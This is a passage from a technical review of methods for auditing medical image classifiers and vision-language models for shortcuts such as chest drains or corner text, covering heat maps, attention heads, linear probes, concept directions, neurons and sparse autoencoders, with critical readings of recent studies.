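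The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation gave the cue similar scores whether or not the training images had contained it. Of the methods in this trial that work on any classifier, SHAP did best. It hides groups of neighbouring pixels and measures how the model's output probabilities change, without using the model's internals. SHAP found the tag very reliably but did poorly on the thin lines. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable, gave the most balanced results, but an auditor can't apply it to an existing model.

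### Newer tests on transformers and VLMs

Tests on transformers since 2025 have given conflicting results about which heat map is best. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) favours Grad-CAM on blood cell and breast ultrasound images. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM did no better than random on a vision transformer, while attention rollout did well. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM matched the outlines of foot ulcers better than rollout did, but rollout reflected the model's computation more accurately.

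Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied several heat map methods to a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed image patches, starting with the highest-scored, and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell. The area under the confidence curve should be small if the map has found the patches that matter.

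When the researchers blacked out the patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355. When they made the model ignore the patches instead, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. Black squares probably confuse the model wherever they appear, which hides the difference between a good map and a bad one. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a stronger model.

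VLMs seem to be harder to explain. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) greyed out each of 256 patches of a chest radiograph in turn and recorded how far MedGemma-4B's answer shifted. They then compared these shifts with the model's attention to each patch while it prepared its answer. The rank correlation was −0.098 on PadChest and 0.061 on another dataset, so attention gave almost no information about which patches affected the answer. Five other heat map methods did no better on PadChest.

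The VLM maps placed at most 21.4% of their total score inside radiologists' outlines. Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast them with Grad-CAM maps from two convolutional classifiers, which matched the outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did. However, one classifier's maps placed only 20.9% of their score inside the outlines, slightly less than the best VLM result. The correlation with the effect of hiding patches is stronger evidence against the VLM maps, although greying out one patch at a time can miss a finding that spans several.

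In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) first established which region of the image a model had used. They kept a question only if the VLM answered it correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box a radiologist had drawn, and kept its answer when the editor altered the rest of the image. This left 1,880 cases in which six VLMs answered directly. The table shows how much the area highlighted by each attribution method overlaps with the box, where 100 is a perfect match.

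| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Hiding parts of the image | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention covered nearly 100% of the boxed area, but only because it highlighted almost everything. MedFocus, the researchers' own method, locates 11 anatomical regions, such as the heart and each lung, and blacks them out one at a time or in groups. It then reports the region or group whose removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. Like SHAP, it does not inspect activations.

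The benchmark doesn't test shortcuts. Its filter keeps cases where the model relied on the diseased area, which removes most cases where it relied on something elsewhere in the image. MedFocus would also have trouble identifying a shortcut, because its list contains body parts but not drains or corner text.

### What a location cannot show

Even an accurate heat map cannot pinpoint a cue that has no particular location, such as scanner noise or the traces of the hospital in Zech and colleagues' radiographs. If a model relies on such a cue, the map will be spread out or will highlight an arbitrary area. This may be why the heat maps in the 2022 trial did not reveal the blur. Concept methods look for a pattern in the activations instead of a place in the image, so they can at least target a diffuse cue.

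A map can also highlight the right place without showing which property the model used there. For example, a heat map centred on the optic disc would have looked correct for Sourget and colleagues' glaucoma models, even when the models relied on the disc's size. A bright area over the lung could come from a drain or from the pneumothorax, and with a 7 × 7 grid both can fall within the same cell.

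### A head that attends to corner text

An attention head can be more specific than a heat map because an auditor can switch it off. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026), Muhumuza and Kalenzi reported a head that attends to text in the corner of chest radiographs. They argue that inspecting heads can find a shortcut that tests of a model's output would miss.

They began with ViT-Base/16, a vision transformer that Google had pretrained on everyday photographs. It divides an image into 196 patches and has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The researchers measured how concentrated each head's attention was and how far it reached. On the first radiograph they examined, head 10 in layer 8 placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch containing text. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%, and evenly spread attention would give each patch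 0.5%.

They then ran the model on 200 radiographs from a public COVID-19 collection. For each, they divided the head's average attention to nine patches in the top left corner by its average attention to 36 patches in the centre, which mostly show the lungs. They classed the 123 images (62%) with a ratio above 2 as affected. The ratio averaged 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the rest.

The 34.6% is atypical. In the affected radiographs, the head gave each corner patch 1.64% of its attention on average, or about 15% for all nine together. This is roughly three times what they would get if attention were spread evenly, so the very high ratios also reflect how little attention the head gave the centre.

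To check whether the text was responsible, the researchers first covered the corner with a plain grey square. Attention to the lungs rose, but so did attention to the corner, because the square contrasted with its surroundings. They then used inpainting, which fills an area with texture copied from nearby. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and stayed about the same in the others (a factor of 0.99). This is good evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention. Since the grey square also drew it, the head probably responds to local contrast and not to text as such.

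The same head also favoured the corner in 79% of 200 NIH radiographs. The researchers found other heads that did so in two related models, in 88% of the original images for DeiT-Base and 80% for ViT-Large/16.

The behaviour persisted after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a new task. After the researchers retrained the last two layers on 200 radiographs, 122 of the 123 affected images were still affected. After they retrained all 12 layers, 121 were. The overall share of affected images went from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that training reinforced the shortcut because the text predicts disease, but they did not test this. Alternatively, such brief training may change a head little, whether or not the head is useful.

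### Two readings of the null result

To test whether the head affects diagnoses, the researchers then ablated it by setting its output to zero. They used two other classifiers already fine-tuned on chest radiographs. If the head carries a shortcut, ablating it should change diagnoses more often in affected images than in others.

| What the researchers removed | Diagnoses changed, affected images | Diagnoses changed, other images | *p* |
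|---|---|---|---|
| The head, in a five-class classifier | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| The head, in a pneumonia classifier | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| The head and two others, in the five-class classifier | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier stores the text cue redundantly, so other components make up for the missing heads. If they are right, the shortcut is real but output tests cannot detect it, and it could cause errors at a hospital that labels its images differently.

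Transformers can be redundant, with many heads carrying the same cue. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), a VLM's image captions got worse as researchers removed 5, 10 and then 50 of the heads that contributed most. Removing only three heads could therefore fail to expose such a cue.

The results fit at least as well with the explanation that the model hardly uses the head for diagnosis. Inpainting showed that the corner affects where the head attends, but not that it affects the diagnosis. The head also existed before the model was trained on any radiographs, so it can't have developed because corner text predicts disease, though the model could still have learned to use it during fine-tuning. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) found that, in one medical VLM, the heads most relevant to locating things in everyday photographs were often also the most relevant in medical images. But Muhumuza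 and Kalenzi do not show that their model learned to use the head this way, or that the head still attended to corners in the two classifiers they ablated.

The three-head test adds little support for redundancy because the researchers chose the two extra heads for their concentrated attention, not for attending to text. Neither head placed more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch.

Where a head attends is a poor guide to whether the model's answers depend on it. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) ranked the heads of a general VLM in 12 ways by their attention to the relevant part of an image, then stopped the top 100 heads in each ranking from attending to the image. For two rankings, the probability of the correct answer fell by about 0.12, far more than with any of 250 random sets of heads from the same layers. For the rankings based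 on attention from the last token of the prompt, the drop was no greater than with random heads. Muhumuza and Kalenzi did not compare against random heads, so it is unclear whether changing 5% of diagnoses is a large or small effect for one head.

The counts are also small. In the five-class classifier, 4.9% of the affected images is six radiographs, and 5.2% of the others is four. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 6 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

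Running the inpainted radiographs through the two classifiers would help tell the explanations apart. If the classifiers rely on the text through many components, removing it from the image should change some diagnoses, even though removing three heads made no particular difference. If they hardly use the text, the diagnoses should mostly stay the same. The researchers already made the images but report only how the head's attention changed.

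This would be an ordinary output test, much like DeGrave and colleagues' swaps of side markers, so the null ablations do not show that output tests would miss the shortcut. The search through the attention heads pointed to corner text without anyone labelling it, but an auditor who looked at a few of the radiographs would probably have suspected it too.

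## Probes and concept directions

With probes and concept directions, unlike with heat maps, the auditor starts by naming a property, such as the presence of a chest drain, and then looks for it in the model's activations.

### Training a linear probe

To find out whether a vision encoder represents drains, an auditor needs images with a drain label and access to the encoder's activations. The encoder stays frozen. The auditor runs each image through it, records the activation **h** at one layer, and fits a logistic regression:

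*p*(drain) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*)

Training adjusts only the weights **w** and the constant *b*. The auditor then measures the probe's AUROC on new patients. Repeating this at every layer shows where the property becomes readable. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study how image classes become easier to separate from layer to layer.

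A VLM that generates text computes separate activations for hundreds of tokens, so the auditor also has to choose which token to probe. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) used the last token of the prompt, which comes after both the image and the question. Its probes predicted the correct option in multiple-choice questions about medical images. In one general-purpose VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probe accuracy rose from about 50% at the start of the network to 80.4% at layer 28.

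A VLM's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. On a set of radiology questions, a probe on Gemma-4B's activations was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the model's written answers. The probe had an advantage because it learned from up to 1,000 labelled examples. But when the researchers fine-tuned two VLMs on the full training data, probes trained on 1,000 of the same examples still did better on two of three question sets.

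### Controls

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can succeed for the wrong reasons. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained a second probe on random labels, which it could only learn by its own effort. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

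If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, the 90% says little about the model.

Control labels are more informative when they keep some of the structure of the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a control probe could use the position but nothing more specific. An auditor can similarly shuffle drain labels separately among images with and without a pneumothorax. A control probe can then predict drains only through the diagnosis, and the real probe has to outperform it.

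Other controls rule out other explanations:

- Retraining the probe on a model with random weights, as in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), shows how much it can read without anything the model learned.
- Keeping all images of one patient on the same side of the split prevents the probe from recognising patients. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) did the equivalent with altered copies of an image.
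- Replacing the image with a blank or mismatched one shows how much the probe reads from the question.

The last of these matters most for VLMs. On one question set, Nourbakhsh and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 82.4% with the correct images, 67.2% when retrained with blank images, and 66.5% with mismatched ones. The image contributed about 15 percentage points, and much of the remaining accuracy came from the text.

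A probe can also take a shortcut. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), probes were trained to predict the colour of one node in a diagram. They reached 100% accuracy on some image patches by detecting whatever colour was there, without identifying the node. The researchers added diagrams that lacked the node and trained the probe to answer "not applicable" for them. A drain probe could similarly learn to detect any bright line, so its training images should include patients with other tubes and wires but no drain.

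### Readable but not used

Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the information is available in the model. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, therefore intervened on the model to test whether it used that information.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how far the two can diverge. They took 230,697 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, froze six vision encoders, and trained linear classifiers for ten findings. For each of 24 patient attributes, they used regression to estimate the part of the embedding *X* that the attribute *a* predicts, subtracted it, and retrained the classifier on the rest:

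*X*′ = *X* − *X̂*(*a*)

dependence = AUROC(*X*) − AUROC(*X*′)

| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for the attribute | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read and one of the least useful for predicting the findings. The strength of the statistical association between attribute and finding explained about half of the variation in dependence, and the attribute's readability explained less than one additional percentage point.

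Heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, so subtracting information about it also removes genuine signs of several findings. The results therefore do not show that heart failure is a shortcut. They also do not fully rule out sex as a shortcut. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each subtraction, so they measured whether a classifier needs the information, not whether an already trained one uses it. The subtraction was also linear, and a small neural network could still predict sex from what remained, with an AUROC of 0.97.

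Subtracting race barely reduced the performance gap between race groups. The difference in AUROC between the best and worst of four groups averaged 0.071 across the six encoders before subtraction and 0.070 after. An auditor who found readable race information and a performance gap in the same model could easily make the mistake of concluding that one caused the other.

### Seventeen probes in MedCLIP

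Pedersen and colleagues trained probes to predict the disease rather than the suspected cue, then compared the probes' outputs on images with and without the cue. They attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's frozen image encoder, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the final output. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance between its predicted probability and 0.5.

On the NIH radiographs, confidence about pneumothorax stayed low through the first 13 blocks, then reached 0.35 to 0.41 in images with the disease and stayed below 0.25 in images without it. Among the images without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher when a drain was present. Pedersen and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Boland and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in image classifiers. In that work, small local cues, such as a red square, affected confidence in late layers, while noise across the whole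 image affected it earlier. The late divergence on the radiographs is consistent with this pattern, since a drain is a local cue.

It also fits a model that recognises the pneumothorax itself, which is a local finding too. The confidence measure doesn't distinguish positive from negative predictions, since probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 both give 0.45. Higher confidence in healthy patients with drains could therefore mean more false alarms or more certain correct answers. The final probe's small AUROC gap (0.840 with drains, 0.812 without) doesn't show which, and it relies on unreliable drain labels. A probe for the drain at each layer would at least have shown where drains become readable.

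The evidence on scanners is even weaker. In PadChest, confidence about pneumothorax rose sharply at block 3, which resembles the effect of planted noise. But the test set contained only four pneumothorax images from one of the two scanner manufacturers, and that manufacturer's images also have an "R" in the corner, a local cue. The confidence curves for the two scanners were similar for an enlarged heart, which had more than 900 positive images from each manufacturer.

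### Reading a probe within each diagnosis

A probe trained to predict whether a patient has a chest drain can do so by detecting pneumothorax, because most patients with a drain have that condition.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show how to separate the two. They used CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which experts had outlined the drains. The researchers divided the images into five test sets, each with roughly these numbers:

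| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 251 | 389 |
| No pneumothorax | 34 | 3,174 |

Suppose a score for "drain" is simply the correct diagnosis, 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise. Of the 285 images with a drain, 88.1% show a pneumothorax, compared with 10.9% of the 3,563 without one. Now draw one image at random from each group:

- The drain image has the higher score if it shows a pneumothorax and the other image does not, which has a probability of 0.881 × 0.891 = 0.785.
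- The scores tie if both images have the same diagnosis, which has a probability of 0.881 × 0.109 + 0.119 × 0.891 = 0.202.

Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.785 + 0.101 = 0.886. A probe could reach about 0.89 without any information about drains beyond the diagnosis. In general, if π₁ and π₀ are the shares of patients with the disease among those with and without the cue,

AUROC from the diagnosis alone = ½ + |π₁ − π₀| / 2

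He and colleagues therefore compared images with and without drains only within the same diagnosis, then averaged the two AUROCs:

AUROC within diagnosis = *v*₁ × AUROC(pneumothorax) + *v*₀ × AUROC(no pneumothorax)

Each group is weighted by the number of pairs it supplies. Predicting from the diagnosis alone now scores 0.5. On RAD-DINO's embeddings, the better of a linear probe and a small neural network scored 0.934 overall and 0.870 within diagnosis. The linear probe scored 0.822 within diagnosis. This is good evidence that RAD-DINO encodes drains, or something that accompanies them even among patients with the same diagnosis, such as a larger pneumothorax or other equipment.

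The images without a pneumothorax contribute 34 × 3,174 = 107,916 pairs to the average, and those with one contribute 251 × 389 = 97,639. More than half of the weight therefore depends on just 34 images with drains, so an auditor should also report the two AUROCs separately.

A probe can score below 0.886 overall even when the embeddings still contain drain information. He and colleagues applied LEACE, a method that changes embeddings so that images with and without drains have the same average. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE then scores exactly 0.5. On new images, the better of the two probe types scored 0.804 overall, below the 0.886 that diagnosis alone would give, but it still scored 0.771 within diagnosis.

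LEACE had also removed part of the pneumothorax signal, because images with drains show the disease more often, so the difference between the average images with and without drains partly reflects the disease. The AUROC of a linear pneumothorax classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731. When the researchers instead equalised the two averages within each diagnosis, it fell only to 0.865, and drains remained about as readable (0.767).

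The same reasoning can test a model's output. On the original embeddings, the linear classifier's pneumothorax score predicted drains with an AUROC of 0.909. A score that depended only on the diagnosis could not exceed 0.886, so the classifier's score also varied with something linked to drains. The classifier was also better at distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from images with neither disease nor drain (0.949) than at distinguishing untreated ones from the same images (0.886). Either reliance on drains or the larger size of treated pneumothoraces, if they are larger, would explain both results.

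### Probing whether an answer came from the image

Researchers also use probes to look for signs that a VLM answered without using the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) built on the finding that VLMs often describe images they were not given. They asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, each question with and without its image.

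They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They labelled it as not mirage-like if the model said it could not answer when the image was missing. To stop the probes from just learning which topics produce mirages, they reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of versions with opposite labels. The probes then predicted the label from activations recorded with the image present.

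| Questions | Model | Linear probe | Text-only classifier | Training examples available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology (VQA-RAD) | Ovis | 75.0% | 61.9% | 98 |
| Radiology (VQA-RAD) | Qwen | 72.0% | 59.1% | 222 |
| Medical exams (MedXpertQA) | Ovis | 68.0% | 66.7% | 18 |
| Medical exams (MedXpertQA) | Qwen | 57.2% | 45.5% | 202 |

The main control is a text-only classifier that used the words of the model's response. The probes clearly outperformed it on the radiology questions, so the activations contained information that the wording did not reveal. For Ovis on the exam questions, the margin was tiny and the researchers had only 18 training examples.

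A different probe reached 97.4% for Ovis and 96.0% for Qwen on the radiology questions. It used the difference between the activations with and without the image. But the response without the image also helped define the labels, so the probe's input included part of what it was supposed to predict.

The labels are the larger weakness. If a model guesses "no" without a radiograph and correctly answers "no" after using it, the two responses may be similar enough for the answer to be labelled a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a behavioural proxy and did not intervene on the activations to test it. With an accuracy near 75%, the probe cannot reliably flag individual answers. Swapping the image tests more directly whether a model uses it, but neither method would flag an answer based on a drain visible in the image.

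### From a probe to a concept direction

The weights of a probe define a direction in activation space. Dividing them by their length gives a concept direction **v** = **w** / ‖**w**‖. If *S* is the model's score for a diagnosis and **a** is the activation for one image, a small step ε in that direction changes the score by approximately

*S*(**a** + ε**v**) − *S*(**a**) ≈ ε × (∇*S*(**a**) · **v**)

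The term in brackets is the directional derivative. The gradient ∇*S* gives the score's sensitivity to each number in the activation, and its dot product with **v** gives the sensitivity to the concept. If the derivative for "drain" is 0.5, a step of 0.1 towards "drain" raises the score by about 0.05. For a linear classifier with weights **u**, the gradient is **u** everywhere, so the derivative is **u** · **v**. Calculating this derivative therefore compares the classifier's weights with the probe's, as the fetal ultrasound study did.

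Been Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in 2018. A user supplies example images of a concept and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other images. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary and points toward the concept examples. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which a small shift in the activations along this vector would raise the model's output for that class.

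The derivative measures the model's sensitivity to changes along **v**, which a probe alone does not. But it describes only the effect of a small step, and moving along **v** may produce activations that no real image would.

A concept direction can also mix the cue with the disease. The simplest direction is the difference between the average activations of images with and without drains. Suppose a pneumothorax adds a vector **p** to the activation and a drain adds **t**. With the proportions in CANDID-PTX, the difference is

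**t** + (0.881 − 0.109)**p** = **t** + 0.77**p**

A model that responds to **p** and ignores **t** would still have a positive derivative along this direction, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that it relies on drains. Calculating the difference within each diagnosis removes the **p** term. Regression can also separate the two, but less reliably when there are few images.

### Visual Concept Ranking, step by step

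TCAV requires a user to think of the concept and collect examples of it. Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), from Janizek and colleagues, automatically tests thousands of words on a VLM that generates text.

A separate image-text matching model, OpenCLIP, first scores how well each image *i* matches each word *k*. If φ(*i*) and φ(*k*) are its embeddings of the two, the label is their cosine similarity:

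*Y*ᵢₖ = φ(*i*) · φ(*k*) / (‖φ(*i*)‖ ‖φ(*k*)‖)

The word list can contain the 20,000 most common English words, plus medical terms. Nobody has to label an image by hand.

The audited VLM then receives each image with a fixed prompt, and the researchers record its activation at the prompt's last token. If the rows of *A* are these activations and **y**ₖ holds the labels for word *k*, a regression finds the weights that best predict the labels:

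**w**ₖ = the **w** that minimises ‖*A***w** − **y**ₖ‖² + λ‖**w**‖²

The λ term keeps the weights small, which is necessary because each activation contains thousands of numbers while the auditor may have only a few hundred images. Scaling **w**ₖ to length 1 gives the concept direction **v**ₖ.

For skin images, the model's score is the average log-probability of the *L* tokens that spell "malignant":

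*S*ᵢ = (1 / *L*) Σₜ log *P*(tokenₜ | image *i*, earlier tokens)

The importance of word *k* is the average directional derivative over all *N* images:

ψₖ = (1 / *N*) Σᵢ ∇*S*(**a**ᵢ) · **v**ₖ

A positive value means that strengthening the concept makes "malignant" more likely. Finally, the researchers repeat the procedure on random resamples of the images and test whether the average ψₖ differs from zero. With *K* words, they require *p* < 0.05 / *K*, or 0.0000025 for 20,000 words. Resamples of the same images are not independent, and running more of them lowers *p* without adding patients. The threshold is therefore less strict than it looks, and the size of ψₖ is more informative than its significance.

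Testing 20,000 words on 328 skin images took around 90 seconds or less on one graphics card. But VCR needs gradients, so it doesn't work on a model that a supplier offers only through an online interface.

### Validation on simple shapes

Janizek and colleagues validated VCR on drawings of simple shapes. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an open VLM, to call each drawing "positive" or "negative", and varied how strongly a feature such as colour or shape predicted the label. They measured the feature's true effect as the difference in the probability of "positive" between balanced test images with and without it. Over 800 comparisons, the correlation between VCR's importance scores and the true effects was 0.53. It exceeded 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, but VCR failed on the other two, left versus right and top versus bottom.

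A harder test included a misleading feature. In training, one feature always accompanied positive drawings, while the misleading feature appeared in 10% of positive drawings and 90% of negative ones. The audit images reversed this second pattern, with the misleading feature in 80% of positive drawings and 20% of negative ones. VCR gave the correct sign for the misleading feature's effect on the model in 92% of 60 runs.

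A correlational method scored only 18%. It was similar to MA-MONET, an earlier tool that labels images with concepts and searches for those that co-occur with the model's outputs. Training had linked the misleading feature to "negative", but in the audit images the feature tended to appear in positive cases. The model mostly answered correctly, so its "positive" answers co-occurred with the feature. A hospital's own images can mislead a correlational audit in the same way. When the training and audit images had similar correlations, the correlational method did slightly better than VCR. It also needs no access to the model's internals.

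The 92% may slightly overstate how well VCR works. For two pairs of features, the names the researchers expected had no significant effect, so they switched to names that ranked highly in the results, such as "loops" for an empty circle. An auditor searching for an unknown cue couldn't choose names this way, because they wouldn't know which feature the names should match. Drawings with one or two features are also much simpler than radiographs.

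An ordinary output test on images with every combination of features provided the true effects. An auditor who can label the cue and collect such images can measure its effect directly with that test. VCR is more useful before anyone knows which cue to label.

### What the method found in medical images

Two of the concepts that raised OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct's malignancy score on photographs of skin lesions were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The images that best matched these concepts showed blue and purple surgical ink instead of tattoos or bleeds.

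The effect depended on the prompt. When the prompt contained no example images with diagnoses, ink-related concepts mattered for both lighter and darker skin. When it did, they mattered only for darker skin. To test this, the researchers generated pictures of plain skin and drew four purple dots on each. The dots affected the malignancy score in the three conditions that VCR had predicted, but not for lighter skin when the prompt included examples. An audit that used only one prompt or one skin tone could have missed this pattern.

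For OpenFlamingo-4B, "collar", "neck" and "teeth" lowered the malignancy score, and the best-matching images showed faces and necks. "Hair" also lowered it, but mostly matched images of scalps. The researchers placed generated skin on face and scalp backgrounds, and both scored significantly lower than plain skin. Such a model could miss cancers on the head. Whether the background counts as a shortcut depends on how well a lesion's site predicts its risk, which a dermatologist would have to judge.

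These edits are much stronger evidence than the concept scores alone. However, none of the generated skin contained a lesion, so the tests do not show how often ink or a face would change a real diagnosis. The researchers also made ten altered copies of each image, and these are not independent cases.

When OpenFlamingo-4B separated normal from abnormal images in a set of 400 CheXpert chest radiographs, "wiring" was one of the top concepts. This concept matched pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other devices. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, since the devices show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. They did not edit the wires out of the images, so the model's reliance on them remains a hypothesis.

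In each case, a person had to look at the best-matching images to learn what the word meant. An auditor who trusted the names would have investigated tattoos and bleeding instead of ink. VCR also depends on OpenCLIP recognising the cue and on the list containing a word close to it. It found devices through the word "wiring", but a faint scanner pattern may have no suitable word.

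## Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

With neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, the auditor picks one unit of the model's internal activity, looks at the images that activate it most strongly, and only then decides what it represents, whereas an audit with probes or concept directions starts from a named cue. Interpreting a unit from its images works only if it responds to something recognisable.

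### Why a neuron may respond to several things

A small example shows how superposition lets several things share the same neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent drains, pacemakers and side markers. It can give each its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

drain = (1, 0); pacemaker = (−0.5, 0.87); marker = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's value now changes for all three, so it has no single meaning. The next layer can still recover what is in the image by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and discarding negative results. For an image with only a drain, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the drain remains. For an image with a drain and a pacemaker, the dot products are 0.5 for each of them and −1 for the marker. But if all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few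 of the things appear in the same image.

Researchers long attributed the fact that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things to superposition. In the best-known case, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early classifier of everyday photographs, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### The case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. On this account, the deep layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because of faults in its architecture and weak inspection tools. The paper reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. It also argues that a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions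 have often developed from one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor still examines.

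Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons that could be used to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

In a LessWrong reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) disputes how far the first result applies. The reply used the same 2.9% limit on 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but that was still about 286,000 neurons per token, compared with 14,000. An auditor would therefore have more neurons to examine for each answer from a large model. inneratom-ai has not tested whether each neuron has a single function, but plans to do so next.

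In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

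A neuron can have one clear effect on the answer and still hide a shortcut. For example, a neuron might push the answer towards "pneumothorax" when it detects either a chest drain or the edge of a collapsed lung. Its effect is the same in both cases, so the auditor also has to look at the inputs that activate it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned language models. This is encouraging for audits, and reading neurons requires no extra training. But the evidence comes from language models and classifiers of everyday photographs, so it is unclear whether neurons in a chest X-ray encoder are equally easy to read. Goodfire's own audit of such an encoder, published in November 2026, used an SAE.

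### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate small network that tries to undo superposition. The auditor trains it on the model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. In their study of MedCLIP's image encoder, Renzulli and colleagues used the basic form. For an activation **x**, the SAE's encoder computes a list of feature strengths **z**, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

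**z** = ReLU(*W*_enc(**x** − **b**_pre) + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = *W*_dec **z** + **b**_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*_dec is one feature's direction in activation space, so the rebuilt activation **x̂** is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions. Training minimises

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active features, so most features stay at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

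MedCLIP's embeddings contain 512 numbers, and the SAE's dictionary had 8,192 features, 16 times as many. About 16 features (0.2%) were active for a typical image, and together they reproduced 98% of the variation in the embeddings. About 30% of the features were never active.

Newer SAEs set the number of active features directly by keeping only the *k* largest activations. A Matryoshka SAE also trains several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first features capture broad patterns and later ones add detail.

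### An audit, step by step

With a trained classifier and a set of labelled images, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Record the activations for many images and train the SAE on them.
2. Rank the features by how well each one separates images with the diagnosis from those without it. An AUROC of 0.1 is as informative as 0.9, because a feature can also mark healthy patients.
3. For each top feature, collect the images that activate it most strongly and highlight where it is active.
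4. Ask a person or a VLM for a short name. Then test the name by checking whether a judge who knows only the name can pick out new images that activate the feature.
5. Flag every feature whose name describes something other than the disease.

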